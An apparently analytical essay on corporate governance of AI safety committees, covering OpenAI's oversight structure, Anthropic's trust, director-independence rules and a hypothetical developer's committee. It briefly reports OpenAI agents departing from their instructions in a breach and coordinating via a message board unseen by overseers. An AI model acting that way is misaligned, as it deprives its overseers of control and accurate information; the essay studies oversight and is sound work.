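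In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the company's response to the Hugging Face breach, telling the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

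### Staff, overlapping boards and customers

A safety committee needs staff to interpret the warnings it receives. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to helping them oversee the PBC. Paragraph 13 of the Memorandum requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the personnel and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The committee could therefore demand staff, but whether it has done so is unknown because the agreement on services is not public.

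Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and the PBC, was asked in the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the researchers work for the PBC, which is true. But the nonprofit's committee can overrule the PBC on safety, and to do that well it needs some technical advice from people who do not work for the managers it reviews.

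Critics are also concerned about the overlap between the boards. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Overlap has some practical value, since directors who know the PBC's plans can spot problems early. However, it also means that most of the people who are meant to check the PBC help to run it. The PBC's shareholders can also remove up to a third of its directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. A director on both boards who kept blocking releases could therefore lose the PBC seat, though not the nonprofit one.

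The overlap grew in July 2026, when two more directors joined. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, would sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. A customer that has built its business around OpenAI's tools may want the next model soon, or may care especially that it is safe. The conflict would matter most if either man joined the SSC, which the Memorandum would allow.

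The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the PBC. It received about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and a warrant for more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. Paragraph 8 forbids the members to consider such interests, and none of the money goes to them personally. Still, a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board has an interest in the PBC's growth through the nonprofit, despite not having a PBC director's duties.

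In September 2026 the campaign graded OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. "Presumed compliant" roughly means that the campaign saw no public sign of a breach but also no proof of compliance.

| Paragraph | Commitment | Assessment by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right | Presumed compliant |
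| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | The SSC can halt releases | Compliant |
| 13 | The PBC provides staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only the nonprofit | To be determined |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| 16 | Three PBC committees consist only of independent directors | Uncertain |
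| 19 | 21 days' notice of major changes | Presumed compliant |
| 21 | Annual training for directors on both boards | Presumed compliant |

These gradings come from an advocacy group that thinks the restructuring was a loss for the public, and some are debatable. Paragraph 8, for example, forbids decisions made for the shareholders' benefit. The Hugging Face breach is evidence of bad safety decisions, but not necessarily of decisions made for that reason. The gradings are more useful for showing how little anyone can verify. Of the commitments in the table, only the power to halt releases gets a clear pass, and that grade rests mainly on testimony that OpenAI's opponent obtained by suing.

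### Did Paul Christiano's appointment meet the deadline?

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second nonprofit-only director. The campaign's September report noted that OpenAI had not yet named one. Soon afterwards the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

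Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His old job or his government role might count against him under some independence tests, but he gives the committee a second specialist in AI safety.

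Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's wording, because the nonprofit's board now has two directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's wording is less clear. He counts if a "current" director means someone on the board at the one-year deadline. If it means someone who was on the board when the parties signed in October 2025, he does not, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board by the deadline.

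The second reading is more natural, since the paragraph's evident purpose is to have nonprofit directors with no duties to the PBC. There is some case for the stricter reading, because adding a new director leaves the existing overlap unchanged, whereas moving a current director would have reduced it. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two attorneys general.

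In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members took it. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI publishes too little about the SSC's decisions for anyone to judge the committee that way.

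### Anthropic's committee and its trust

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), is dated 26 October.

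Neither of the committee's two members is an Anthropic executive, but either can block a decision. Northmoor's committee ends up in the same position after its regulator resigns.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company faithful to its mission as commercial pressure grows, gave both men their seats. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no right to profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors they elect. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, alongside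 Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

The Trust's trustees are not directors, so it is not a board safety committee. It advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, but its binding power is over who sits on the board. That power could protect a safety committee from the kind of retaliation Northmoor's outsiders face. If Narasimhan and Liddell refused to clear a model, the founders could not vote them off the board as long as the Trust supported them.

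How long the Trust could stand by them is disputed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the share sale and found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the later filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also described the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The two accounts cover different documents and are compatible, but if Mowshowitz is right, the protection is weaker than it looks, because the people who could override the Trust work at the company whose safety it is meant to protect.

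The seven founders also have influence through a company called Founder LLC, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Under the pre-sale arrangements that loops describes, the board had seven seats. The Trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant in early October 2026. The vacancy reduced the Trust's directors from a majority to three of the board's six members, so the board could split evenly, in which case the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote. A resignation can change the balance on a committee in the same way.

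The Trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on that committee, but The Standard names no executive on the safety and risk committee. Under the filing, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special shares are gone. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on such a board only for cause, which would make it harder to remove the members of an uncooperative committee.

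### What Meta's directors could do against a founder

Meta has a much more powerful founder than either company does. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, entities linked to Mark Zuckerberg hold about 56.1% of the votes. A recent dispute over shares, not safety, shows what independent directors can achieve against that much control.

Meta wanted to create a class of non-voting stock, partly to raise money for AI. Zuckerberg wanted to sell some of his shares without losing control. Directors thought this unfair to other shareholders, and a special committee of disinterested and independent directors reviewed the plan. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained* reports that by early September the three directors negotiating with him had discussed resigning if he would not make concessions. They reached a compromise later that month. Zuckerberg can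 sell a limited portion of his shares without losing voting power, and he agreed to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions.

The committee therefore won concessions from a man who had enough votes to approve the new shares alone. But it had some leverage that a safety committee would lack. Because Zuckerberg stood to gain personally, approval by disinterested directors would help protect the deal from lawsuits, and Meta had abandoned a similar plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. A founder who wants to release a model doesn't need that protection, so a safety committee could mainly threaten to resign in public, a threat that would work at most once.

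### Alphabet, xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft

Google DeepMind gives safety work to internal councils made up of company staff, which makes them management bodies. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. A board committee would most naturally belong to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. xAI is in a similar position because it is now part of SpaceX. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the company as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A committee of SpaceX's board would also have to consider the rocket business.

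Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, has used an existing committee. Its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* assigns oversight of its AI policies to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also covers several other subjects. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so its directors should find it easier than Meta's to overrule the chief executive. But they reversed themselves over Jensen Huang in November 2026 after lobbying by President Trump, which suggests that other kinds of pressure can constrain directors as a controlling shareholder would.

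It is unclear whether any of the six signatories has formally named a committee to meet the Accord. OpenAI's SSC is the obvious candidate at that company, but it predates the Accord by two years. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could also fill the role, but Reuters' account of it does not link it to the Accord. Since the Accord does not ask companies to announce their choice, a signatory could decide that its audit committee was enough without telling anyone outside the company.

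### Twelve written policies compared

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process, which includes board oversight.

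The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. The scores cover many subjects besides board oversight, so a low score does not prove that a company's board is weak. They do suggest that developers had not written down much of their risk management nine months before six of them promised a committee.

The study graded documents, which can make a committee's oversight look stronger or weaker than it is. OpenAI's committee already had power over releases on paper when the company's agents started using their message board, but a good grade for that power would not have shown whether anyone told the committee. A policy can also understate what a company has agreed to do. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, so it still left out the SSC's place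 in the new structure and its power to stop a release. Grading only that policy would have missed the strongest powers that any AI developer is known to have given a board safety committee.

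## Who should count as independent?

A drafter defining independence for a safety committee can borrow from the federal rule on audit committees, the stock exchanges' listing standards or Delaware company law. Those definitions were written for decisions about accounts, executive pay and conflicted deals, where the usual worry is that a director will favour managers or a dominant owner over the other shareholders.

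False financial accounts hurt shareholders, so a director who owns many shares has a good reason to want accurate ones. But a dangerous model may do most of its harm to people outside the company, while shareholders and managers both profit from an early release. A director who owns many shares can therefore be fully independent of management and still have a lot to gain from approving a model too soon.

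### The federal test: fees and control

The eCFR text of Rule 10A-3 sets no minimum for its ban on fees, so even a few hundred dollars in consulting fees would disqualify an audit committee member. Board pay of any size is exempt, and so is a fixed pension for past work, as long as it does not depend on continued service.

The ban also covers some indirect payments. A member fails the independence test if the company pays such a fee to their spouse, or to a child who is a minor or lives with them. A member also fails if they are a partner or executive officer of a firm that provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advice. That list does not include computing power, chips or data, which are a frontier developer's biggest purchases, so the chief executive of its main cloud supplier could pass this test.

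According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, the SEC left out other commercial relationships because it expected the exchanges to add their own restrictions. It also applied the bans only to current ties, so the federal rule alone would let a consultant join the committee days after they stopped taking fees.

The separate ban on affiliates also covers anyone under the same controller as the company. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies, whether by votes, contract or other means. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains that whether someone has control depends on all the facts and circumstances, which makes it hard to predict. The SEC therefore added a safe harbour, which guarantees that anyone who owns no more than 10% of any class of the company's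 voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling it.

Owning more than 10% does not create a presumption of control. Northmoor's fund partner, whose fund owns 12%, could not use the safe harbour, but she could argue that nobody else controls a company whose founder has 60% of the votes. The words "any class" also matter at start-ups, which often issue separate classes of shares to early investors. A fund with 5% of a company's shares might hold most of one class.

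### The stock exchanges' tests

The exchanges add bright-line tests that cover past ties as well as current ones. The table lists the main tests, from the 2026 copy of the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* and from Nasdaq's Rule 5605.

| Tie | NYSE: not independent if | Nasdaq: not independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The company employed the director within the last three years | Same |
| Pay, other than for board service | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years | Same |
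| Business payments | The director now works for a firm that paid or received more than $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years | The director is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of a firm that paid or received more than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in the current year or any of the last three |

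Close relatives' ties can also disqualify a director. Under NYSE rules, a director is not independent if their sibling or parent-in-law was an executive officer of the company in the last three years.

The money and time limits both involve some guesswork about when a tie stops mattering. Nasdaq proposed raising its pay limit from $100,000 to the present $120,000, and nobody commented on the proposal (SEC, 2008). According to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, the NYSE first proposed a five-year look-back period and then cut it to three.

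The NYSE's limit on business payments is generous to anyone who works for a very large firm, because the limit depends on that firm's revenue. A cloud company with annual revenue of $100 billion could sell a developer $2 billion of computing power a year, and its chief executive would still pass the test, even if this were the developer's largest cost.

To count as independent, a director must pass the bright-line tests, and the board must also find that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or through an organisation that deals with it. The NYSE tells boards to consider commercial, banking, charitable and family ties, among others, from the organisation's standpoint as well as the director's. Nasdaq similarly requires the board to decide whether any relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment.

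A board could use this finding to exclude every director whose conflict the bright lines miss, but directors are judging a colleague, and in the early years of the rules many companies simply reused the bright lines as their standard. The NYSE also gives boards a reason to ignore shareholdings, because its concern is "independence from management" and it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar in itself.

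### Delaware's test for a particular decision

Stock exchange rules test whether a director is independent in general, whereas Delaware law tests whether a director is disinterested in a particular act or transaction. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that judges decided whether a director was disinterested case by case until 2025. In 2025, the legislature wrote definitions into section 144 of the Delaware Code.

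A disinterested director is not a party to the transaction, has no "material interest" in it, and has no "material relationship" with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit, or an escape from a loss, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A material relationship is a family, financial, professional or other tie with the same likely effect. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* cautions that it is not yet clear how courts will apply these standards.

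The definition of a material interest excludes any benefit that goes to the company or to shareholders generally, which is a large exception where AI safety is concerned. If a release raises Northmoor's share price, every shareholder gains in proportion to their holdings, so even an enormous gain for the fund would not make its partner an interested director.

The amendments also created a presumption for companies with listed shares. If the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, the director is presumed disinterested in any transaction to which they are not a party. A challenger can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". According to Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected that exchange standards generally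 rely on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves. A director who leaves out a conflict could pass the exchange's test and then gain extra protection in court.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments' protections for conflicted deals in February 2026, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) reports. A lower court's decision in June showed that the presumption of independence is hard to overcome. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting SB 21* describes *Ayers v. Foley*, in which a shareholder of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial challenged a $50 million share grant to its founder and chairman, William Foley. The shareholder argued that directors were too close to Foley because they had served on other boards with him, invested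 with him in sports teams and collected board fees for a decade. The court held that these ties did not overcome the presumption, because the shareholder had not shown that any one of them was significant enough. It let part of a separate claim about the directors' own pay go ahead.

Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* points out that the presumption now applies to directors outside the conflicted deals that the statute protects. In *Ayers*, the court applied it when deciding whether the shareholder could sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to sue. A shareholder who accused a listed developer's directors of ignoring safety warnings would probably face the same presumption. A stock exchange's test of ties to management could then help decide who was independent in a dispute about a dangerous model.

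Northmoor's directors would not benefit from the presumption, because the company has no listed shares. If anyone brought a case, a court would apply the definitions to them directly.

### Conflicts of interest at an AI developer

**Shares and options.** None of these tests disqualifies a director just for owning shares, though a very large holding might amount to control. But a developer's value can depend heavily on the date of its next release, especially if it plans to raise money soon afterwards. Options can give a director an even stronger interest in that date than shares do, since they may be worthless unless the price rises. Delaware's definition might exclude a director whose shares vested only when a model launched, because other shareholders would not receive that benefit. Shares that have already vested fall within the exception.

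**Investors, suppliers and customers.** A cloud supplier sells more computing power when a popular model comes out, so its executives may have an interest in the release. Limits on business payments can exclude executives of suppliers and large customers, but whether they do depends on whose revenue the payments are measured against. Some suppliers also invest in the developer. Nasdaq does not count payments that arise solely from investments in the company's securities, so a supplier's executive could have a far larger interest in the developer than the sales figures suggest.

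**Grants and computing credits.** Academic researchers often need access to models and computing power that their universities cannot afford. A developer that provides these gives a researcher a valuable benefit without paying them. The NYSE does not count contributions to tax-exempt organisations as business payments. It requires a company to disclose large contributions only if an independent director is an executive officer of the recipient. A professor who runs a laboratory is not normally an executive officer of the university, so even a grant that pays for the whole laboratory could go undisclosed.

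**Two boards in one group.** Rule 10A-3's ban on affiliates, as published in the eCFR, exempts a director who sits on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate, if they meet the other conditions and take only ordinary board pay. This exemption is reasonable for accounts, because a parent and its subsidiary both need correct figures. It is a poor fit when the parent's committee exists to restrain the subsidiary, as at OpenAI, because a director of both companies may have helped set the release schedule that the committee is reviewing.

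**Rival developers.** The exchange tests cover ties to the company and its group, so a director could own a large stake in a competitor and still pass. That director might profit from delaying the company's releases or from learning what its next model can do. Antitrust law forbids some people from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, but it does not stop a director of one from owning shares in the other. *Not For Private Gain* lists interests elsewhere in the AI sector among the entanglements of OpenAI's directors.

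**Safety funders.** Working for a foundation that pays for safety research and argues for slower development should not by itself disqualify a director, though some developers would call it a conflict. Independence tests exclude people for what they stand to gain, and a cautious opinion is not a financial interest. The director does have a financial interest if the job depends on taking a particular position, or if the foundation has invested in a rival developer. A rule could require the director to disclose the job and exclude them only if the foundation has such an investment. Excluding everyone who has been paid to work on AI risk would remove many of the people best able to judge it.

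Board pay can also compromise a director's independence, although all these tests permit it. A retired director may rely on it for most of their income, and at Northmoor the founder can end that income by removing the director.

### Five candidates for Northmoor's empty seat

Suppose Northmoor has annual revenue of $1 billion and is worth $50 billion. It considers five people for the seat that the nuclear regulator left:

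- **The customer's chief executive** runs an insurance company with revenue of $4 billion, which pays Northmoor $60 million a year to use its models.
- **The former engineer** left Northmoor four years ago and has sold her shares. She designed the first version of the monitoring system that the outside evaluator has just criticised.
- **The professor** receives no money personally. Northmoor gives her laboratory $2 million a year and another $3 million in computing credits. Her university has revenue of $5 billion.
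- **The fund partner** is the other investor on Northmoor's board. His fund holds 8% of each class of voting shares.
- **The retired official** advised Northmoor years ago in return for shares, which finished vesting four years ago. They are now worth $3 million, which is most of his savings.

The federal and exchange rules do not bind an unlisted company, so the table shows what would happen if Northmoor adopted them. To apply Delaware's definition, the table uses approval of the next release as the transaction.

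| Candidate | Rule 10A-3 | NYSE bright lines | Nasdaq bright lines | Board's own finding | Delaware definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's chief executive | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Could go either way | Doubtful |
| Former engineer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Professor | Pass | Pass | Pass | Could go either way | Doubtful |
| Fund partner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
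| Retired official | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |

Applying the federal rule and the two exchanges' bright-line tests to the five candidates gives 15 results, only one of which is a failure. The chief executive fails Nasdaq's test because $60 million is more than $50 million, which is 5% of Northmoor's revenue. She passes the NYSE's test because the limit there is $80 million, which is 2% of her own company's revenue. Her interest in the release is the same in both cases. That interest makes her status doubtful under Delaware's definition, because her company might benefit from the new model in a way that Northmoor's shareholders in general would not.

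The fund partner passes the independence tests more easily, though he has far more money at stake. His fund has a $4 billion stake in Northmoor, so if a prompt release raised the company's value by 5%, the fund would gain $200 million, and he would probably receive part of that. He is within Rule 10A-3's safe harbour, the exchange does not treat owning shares as a bar to independence, and under Delaware's definition his fund's gain is one that all shareholders share.

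The same 5% rise would bring the retired official $150,000. If Northmoor paid him that much for a year's consulting, he would fail both exchanges' pay tests, but no limit applies when the money comes from shares.

The former engineer passes because the look-back period is three years. She would have failed under the five years that the NYSE first proposed. She no longer has a financial interest, but she might be slow to accept that a system she designed has a serious flaw. Northmoor could stop supporting the professor's laboratory, which may discourage her from voting against a release even if nobody mentions it. Even if that support counted as a business payment, the NYSE's limit would be $100 million because her university's revenue is so large.

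### Would a stricter test exclude the experts?

A test that excluded everyone with a substantial interest in the release would rule out the fund partner and the retired official, and probably the customer's chief executive and the professor. Northmoor would be left with the engineer, who built the system under review but has no other obvious conflict. Many other people who understand frontier models have similar ties, so a strict test could leave a committee without expertise. Its members would then depend more on management to explain the evidence.

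The counterargument is that expertise is useful only if a director is willing to act on it. The fund partner might understand the evaluator's report better than anyone else on the board and still persuade himself that the problem can wait until after the launch. A conflict of interest can affect a close decision even when the director is honest. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an expert with a large stake approved a model on its merits, which weakens one of the reasons for having the committee.

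The scarcity of independent experts is real but easy to exaggerate. If each of the Accord's six signatories needed three members, they would need 18 people in total, and not all of them would have to be specialists. Developers do not always choose specialists now. Anthropic's two-member committee consists of a drug company's chief executive and a former government official. OpenAI's committee includes two AI safety researchers, one of whom used to work at OpenAI. Scarcity would be a more convincing argument against a strict independence test if companies were already filling these seats with technical experts whom the test would remove.

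### Ways to keep people with conflicts

Recusal, in which a director with a conflict sits out the decision, is the least disruptive remedy. Delaware's statute already allows a version of it for conflicted deals. It lets a majority of the disinterested directors approve such a deal even if they are too few to make a quorum, and it lets interested directors count towards the quorum. Recusal would work for the customer's chief executive if her company were waiting for one particular product, but not for the fund partner, who has an interest in every major release. He would have to sit out most of the committee's important decisions, which would regularly leave a committee of three with only two members.

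The retired official's conflict would disappear if he sold his shares. That is simple at a listed company, but Northmoor's shares have no public market, and the company may have to approve any sale. Managers could then delay the sale until he had helped them. A promise to sell after the launch would give him an even stronger reason to want the launch to go well, so he should sell before joining the committee, at a price set by someone other than management. The fund partner cannot sell, because the shares belong to the fund. Even if he left the firm, he might keep a right to part of its profit from Northmoor.

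A cooling-off period makes former insiders wait before they qualify as independent. Its length is particularly hard to choose in AI because old loyalties may take years to fade, but technical knowledge also goes out of date. A five-year wait could produce an independent director with an obsolete understanding of the company's systems. Shares remain a conflict however long the wait, so a three-year wait with a requirement to sell all shares would probably be better than a longer wait without that requirement. The engineer could then join the committee but leave the vote on her old monitoring system to others. Nasdaq similarly bars anyone who helped prepare a company's financial statements in the past three years from serving on that company's audit committee.

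Look-back periods also don't cover a director's next job. The nuclear regulator on Northmoor's committee passed every independence test until she left for the company that supplies Northmoor's computing power. A member who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying the supplier or the founder. A rule could stop members from joining the developer, its investors or its main suppliers for a year after they leave, though some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms.

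A committee could also require only a majority of its members to be independent. The exchanges allow limited exceptions of this kind. Nasdaq, for example, lets a director who is not independent join an audit, pay or nominations committee under "exceptional and limited circumstances" (Federal Register, 2012). On the audit committee, Nasdaq limits that member to two years, bars them from serving as chair and requires the company to explain the appointment publicly.

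An independent majority protects a committee only when the independent members agree. If Northmoor's committee consisted of the fund partner and two independent directors, those two could outvote him together, but he would have the deciding vote whenever they disagreed. Disagreement is most likely on close decisions, even among careful people. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring a majority of the independent members to approve any release.

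Giving the conflicted expert a seat without a vote might be simpler. Rule 10A-3 allows something similar at foreign companies, where an affiliate's representative may sit on the audit committee as an observer if that person is not an executive officer. A safety committee that had such observers and an audit committee's power to hire advisers could question the fund partner, the professor and the engineer without letting any of them decide. This answers much of the argument about scarcity, although the voting members would still need to know enough to judge the advice. Observers can also influence a discussion, so the committee should be able to ask them to leave before it votes.

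The remaining proposal, to let an outside body choose the members, addresses a weakness in all these tests. A candidate can have no financial ties to the founder and still owe him the seat. Under Delaware's statute, nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director is interested. The NYSE requires a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors but exempts controlled companies, and a company like Northmoor could claim the exemption even if it listed its shares.

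Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, already elects directors, and the Federal Trade Commission's order had an independent nominating committee choose the members of Facebook's privacy committee. An outside body may search more widely than a founder, who is likely to start with people he knows. But someone has to choose that body's members and decide which interests they may have, so their independence matters too. The body may also value expertise so highly that it picks a partner in a fund that owns shares in the developer, so it would still need a rule about shares.

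## How many members are needed, and with what expertise?

An independence test determines who may sit on a committee, but the minimum number of members needs a separate rule. Delaware law allows a board committee of one director, while the NYSE and Nasdaq require at least three on a listed company's audit committee. When the SEC approved the NYSE's minimum in *NYSE Rulemaking* (1999), it argued that three independent directors who could read financial statements would make the committee more effective. It did not explain why it preferred three to two or four.

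One company had objected that smaller companies should not need three members. NYSE American, a market for smaller companies, lets some of them have two, according to the law blog LawCast. The NYSE also lets a company that has just gone public start with one member, as long as it has two within 90 days and three within a year. Nasdaq proposed the same schedule to the SEC. That schedule would be too slow for a safety committee, since a developer could release several models in a year.

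### Committees of two, three and five

The usual argument for three members is based on how committees vote. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a majority of the committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The table applies these rules to a release that needs the committee's approval, assuming that a recused member leaves the meeting and does not count towards the quorum.

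| Members serving | Quorum | Votes to approve if all attend and vote | Votes to approve if one is recused | Votes to approve if one is recused and another is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | No quorum | No quorum |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No quorum |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | No quorum |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A committee of three is the smallest that can still act when one member is recused. It is also the smallest in which no single member can approve or block a release when everyone votes. But if one member is recused and another is ill, the third cannot act alone. Adding a fourth member does not help, because the quorum rises to three. A committee of five can still act with two members missing, although two of its five members can then approve a release.

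The result changes if the recused member stays in the room, because that member then counts as present and not voting has the same effect as voting against. In a committee of five with one member absent, all three remaining members would have to vote for the release. In a committee of three with one member absent, the quorum would be met, but approval would take two votes and only one member could vote. A company should therefore decide in advance whether recused members leave.

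A sole remaining member can approve a model after the others resign, but not while they are merely absent, because the quorum depends on how many members are serving. (Absence ought to be rare, as Delaware lets directors attend by telephone.)

A company can also easily get round a minimum number of members. Its bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the members, which in a committee of three is one person. Unless the company's documents forbid it, a committee can also hand all its powers to a subcommittee of one. A rule that requires three members but sets no minimum number of votes could therefore leave the decision to a single director. Delaware lets a board require more votes than the default, so a rule could require votes from at least two independent members to approve any release, however many attend. For a committee of five, three votes would be a sensible minimum.

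Stand-ins can keep a small committee working. A Delaware board may name alternate members in advance to replace anyone absent or disqualified. The National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* points out that the statute does not make clear whether alternates count towards the number serving, so the board should state the quorum when it names them. If alternates do count, a committee with three members and two alternates would need a quorum of three instead of two. The bylaws may also let the members who attend a meeting unanimously choose another director to fill in, and the statute does not require that director to be independent. Northmoor has no spare outside directors, so its stand-in would have to be the founder, the finance chief or one of the fund partners.

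All this assumes that a release needs the committee's approval. A missing quorum then delays the release, which gives the company a reason to keep the seats filled. If the company could instead release a model unless the committee objected, a missing quorum would help the managers who want to go ahead.

Research on committee size gives only weak guidance. *Board Characteristics, Accounting Report Integrity, and the Cost of Debt* (Anderson, Mansi and Reeb, 2004) found that S&P 500 companies with larger audit committees tended to pay less to borrow. Lenders may trust these companies' accounts more, but well-run companies may also be able to attract more directors. The study does not identify a best number of members, and low borrowing costs are a poor guide to whether a committee would stop a dangerous release.

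By the arithmetic, a five-member committee is safer than a three-member one, but five members are harder to find. The Accord's six signatories would need 30 members in total instead of 18, and Northmoor would have to enlarge its board. A three-member committee with a qualified alternate and a two-vote minimum would provide most of the added safety with fewer people.

### What accounting and banking rules require

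Every member of an NYSE-listed company's audit committee must be financially literate, or become so within a reasonable time of joining. At least one must have accounting or related financial management expertise. The company's board decides whether a director meets either standard.

The SEC defines an "audit committee financial expert" in more detail. Such a person understands accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee. They have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts about as complex as the company's, or supervised people who did. The SEC does not require companies to have such an expert, but those without one must explain why, according to Securities Lawyer 101.

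Several objections the SEC received in 1999 would probably come up again with AI. A trade association for listed companies warned that requiring every member to be financially literate could exclude people of "exceptional character and/or operational experience", and wanted literacy judged for the committee as a whole. The commission answered that if each member was literate, the committee would be too. A manager of investment funds complained that nobody had set criteria or a timetable for becoming literate. Another commenter predicted that no director would agree to be the named expert, for fear of being sued. The SEC later responded to that fear by stating in its disclosure rules that being named an expert does not add to a director's duties or liability, and a rule for safety committees could easily do the same.

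Large banks must have a risk committee as well as an audit committee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced the risk committee requirement, called for one risk management expert, and let the Federal Reserve set the number of independent directors, as Mondaq's *The Fed Inserts Itself into Corporate Governance* explains. The Federal Reserve did so in Regulation YY. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) applies to bank holding companies with assets of $50 billion to $100 billion, and eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014) covers those with $100 billion or more.

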